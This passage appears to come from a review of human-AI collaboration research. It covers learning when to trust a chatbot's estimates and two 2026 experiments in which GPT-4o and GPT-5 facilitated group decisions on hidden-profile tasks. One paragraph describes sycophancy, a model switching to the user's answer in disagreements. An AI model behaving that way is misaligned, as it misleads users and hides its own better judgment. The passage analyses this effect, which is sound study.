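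Without explanations, the owner learns only how often the chatbot is right. If it explains its estimates, she might notice after a dozen Saturdays that they are good when based on bookings and poor when based on the weather.

Even that takes longer than most experiments last. In the 100-question example, only the 40 questions that one side gets right and the other gets wrong show which side is better, and the model gets 25 of those right. A typical experiment in the reanalysis had 30 questions, which would include about 12 of this kind. With 12, there is a 27 percent chance that the model gets no more than half right and looks no better than the person. To beat the model, the person also has to learn which types of question each side is good at, which means dividing those 12 questions into even smaller groups.

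Sycophancy would slow this learning further. If the model switches to the user's answer in half of their disagreements, the user sees only about 6 informative cases instead of 12. When the shared answer is wrong, the user also blames the model for a mistake it would not have made alone.

Berger and colleagues add that people learn little from feedback when it is late or noisy, or when nothing about a case indicates whether the person or the AI will be right. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out about patients who don't return. Studies that average results over a whole session probably understate the benefit of feedback, because they include the early questions, which people answer before they have learned anything. But the benefit remains unproven, because none of the experiments varied feedback alone.

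### A model that guides a discussion

A language model can also help a group of people without offering its own judgment. Researchers have tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in the 1980s. Each group member gets only some of the facts about several options. All the facts together favour one option, but the facts each member has may favour another. Groups often choose wrongly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

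Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The table shows each city's score, which is the number of good points minus the number of bad ones, according to what each member knew:

| Member | Myloria | Eldoron | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Pink and Red (each) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
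| Orange | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All facts together | 2 | 6 | 0 |

All five members start out preferring Myloria, but Eldoron is clearly the best city. A vote before the discussion would be unanimous and wrong, and averaging the members' scores wouldn't help either.

The 281 groups had ten minutes to talk in a text chat. Some had no facilitator, some saw a short message asking them to share what they knew, and the rest had either another participant or GPT-4o as a facilitator. The model wasn't given the facts about the cities. It posted every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons, and often addressed people who had said little. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 percent of those without a facilitator.

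Yet only 23 percent of groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. If every group had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned, 63 percent of those with GPT-4o and 60 percent of those without a facilitator would have chosen Eldoron. Much of the process loss therefore occurred after members had shared the facts. Groups seem to have given more weight to what they heard about Myloria, the city they all liked at the start.

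A later experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw four ratings of each candidate, and each member also had two that nobody else could see. The facilitator, GPT-5, could read the chat but not the ratings, and it didn't know the right answer. After new messages, it scored how useful each of three actions would be:

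- summarising the discussion
- encouraging a quiet member to speak
- arguing for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon

The AI assistant posted only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with one, whether its messages were public or private. Groups that saw public messages also revealed more of their private ratings of the right candidate than groups without a facilitator, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, not reliably more than groups without a facilitator, so sharing more ratings can't fully explain why groups with a facilitator chose the right candidate more often.

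Part of the gain may come from more agreement. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members would have chosen the right candidate anyway, a facilitator who helped them persuade the third would change the group's result from wrong to right by changing only one person's mind.

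The hiring task was also easier than the city task. Each member's ratings pointed to a different candidate, so one member of every group had reason to favour the right one from the start, whereas nobody in the city task did. The hiring groups also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once the ratings were in the chat, anyone could prove the answer by counting. The groups choosing a city had no such rule and had to weigh friendly residents against humid weather. The hiring task is therefore more like the arithmetic problems on which groups do well than a judgment task, and Córdova and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their facilitator would help when no single fact determines the answer.
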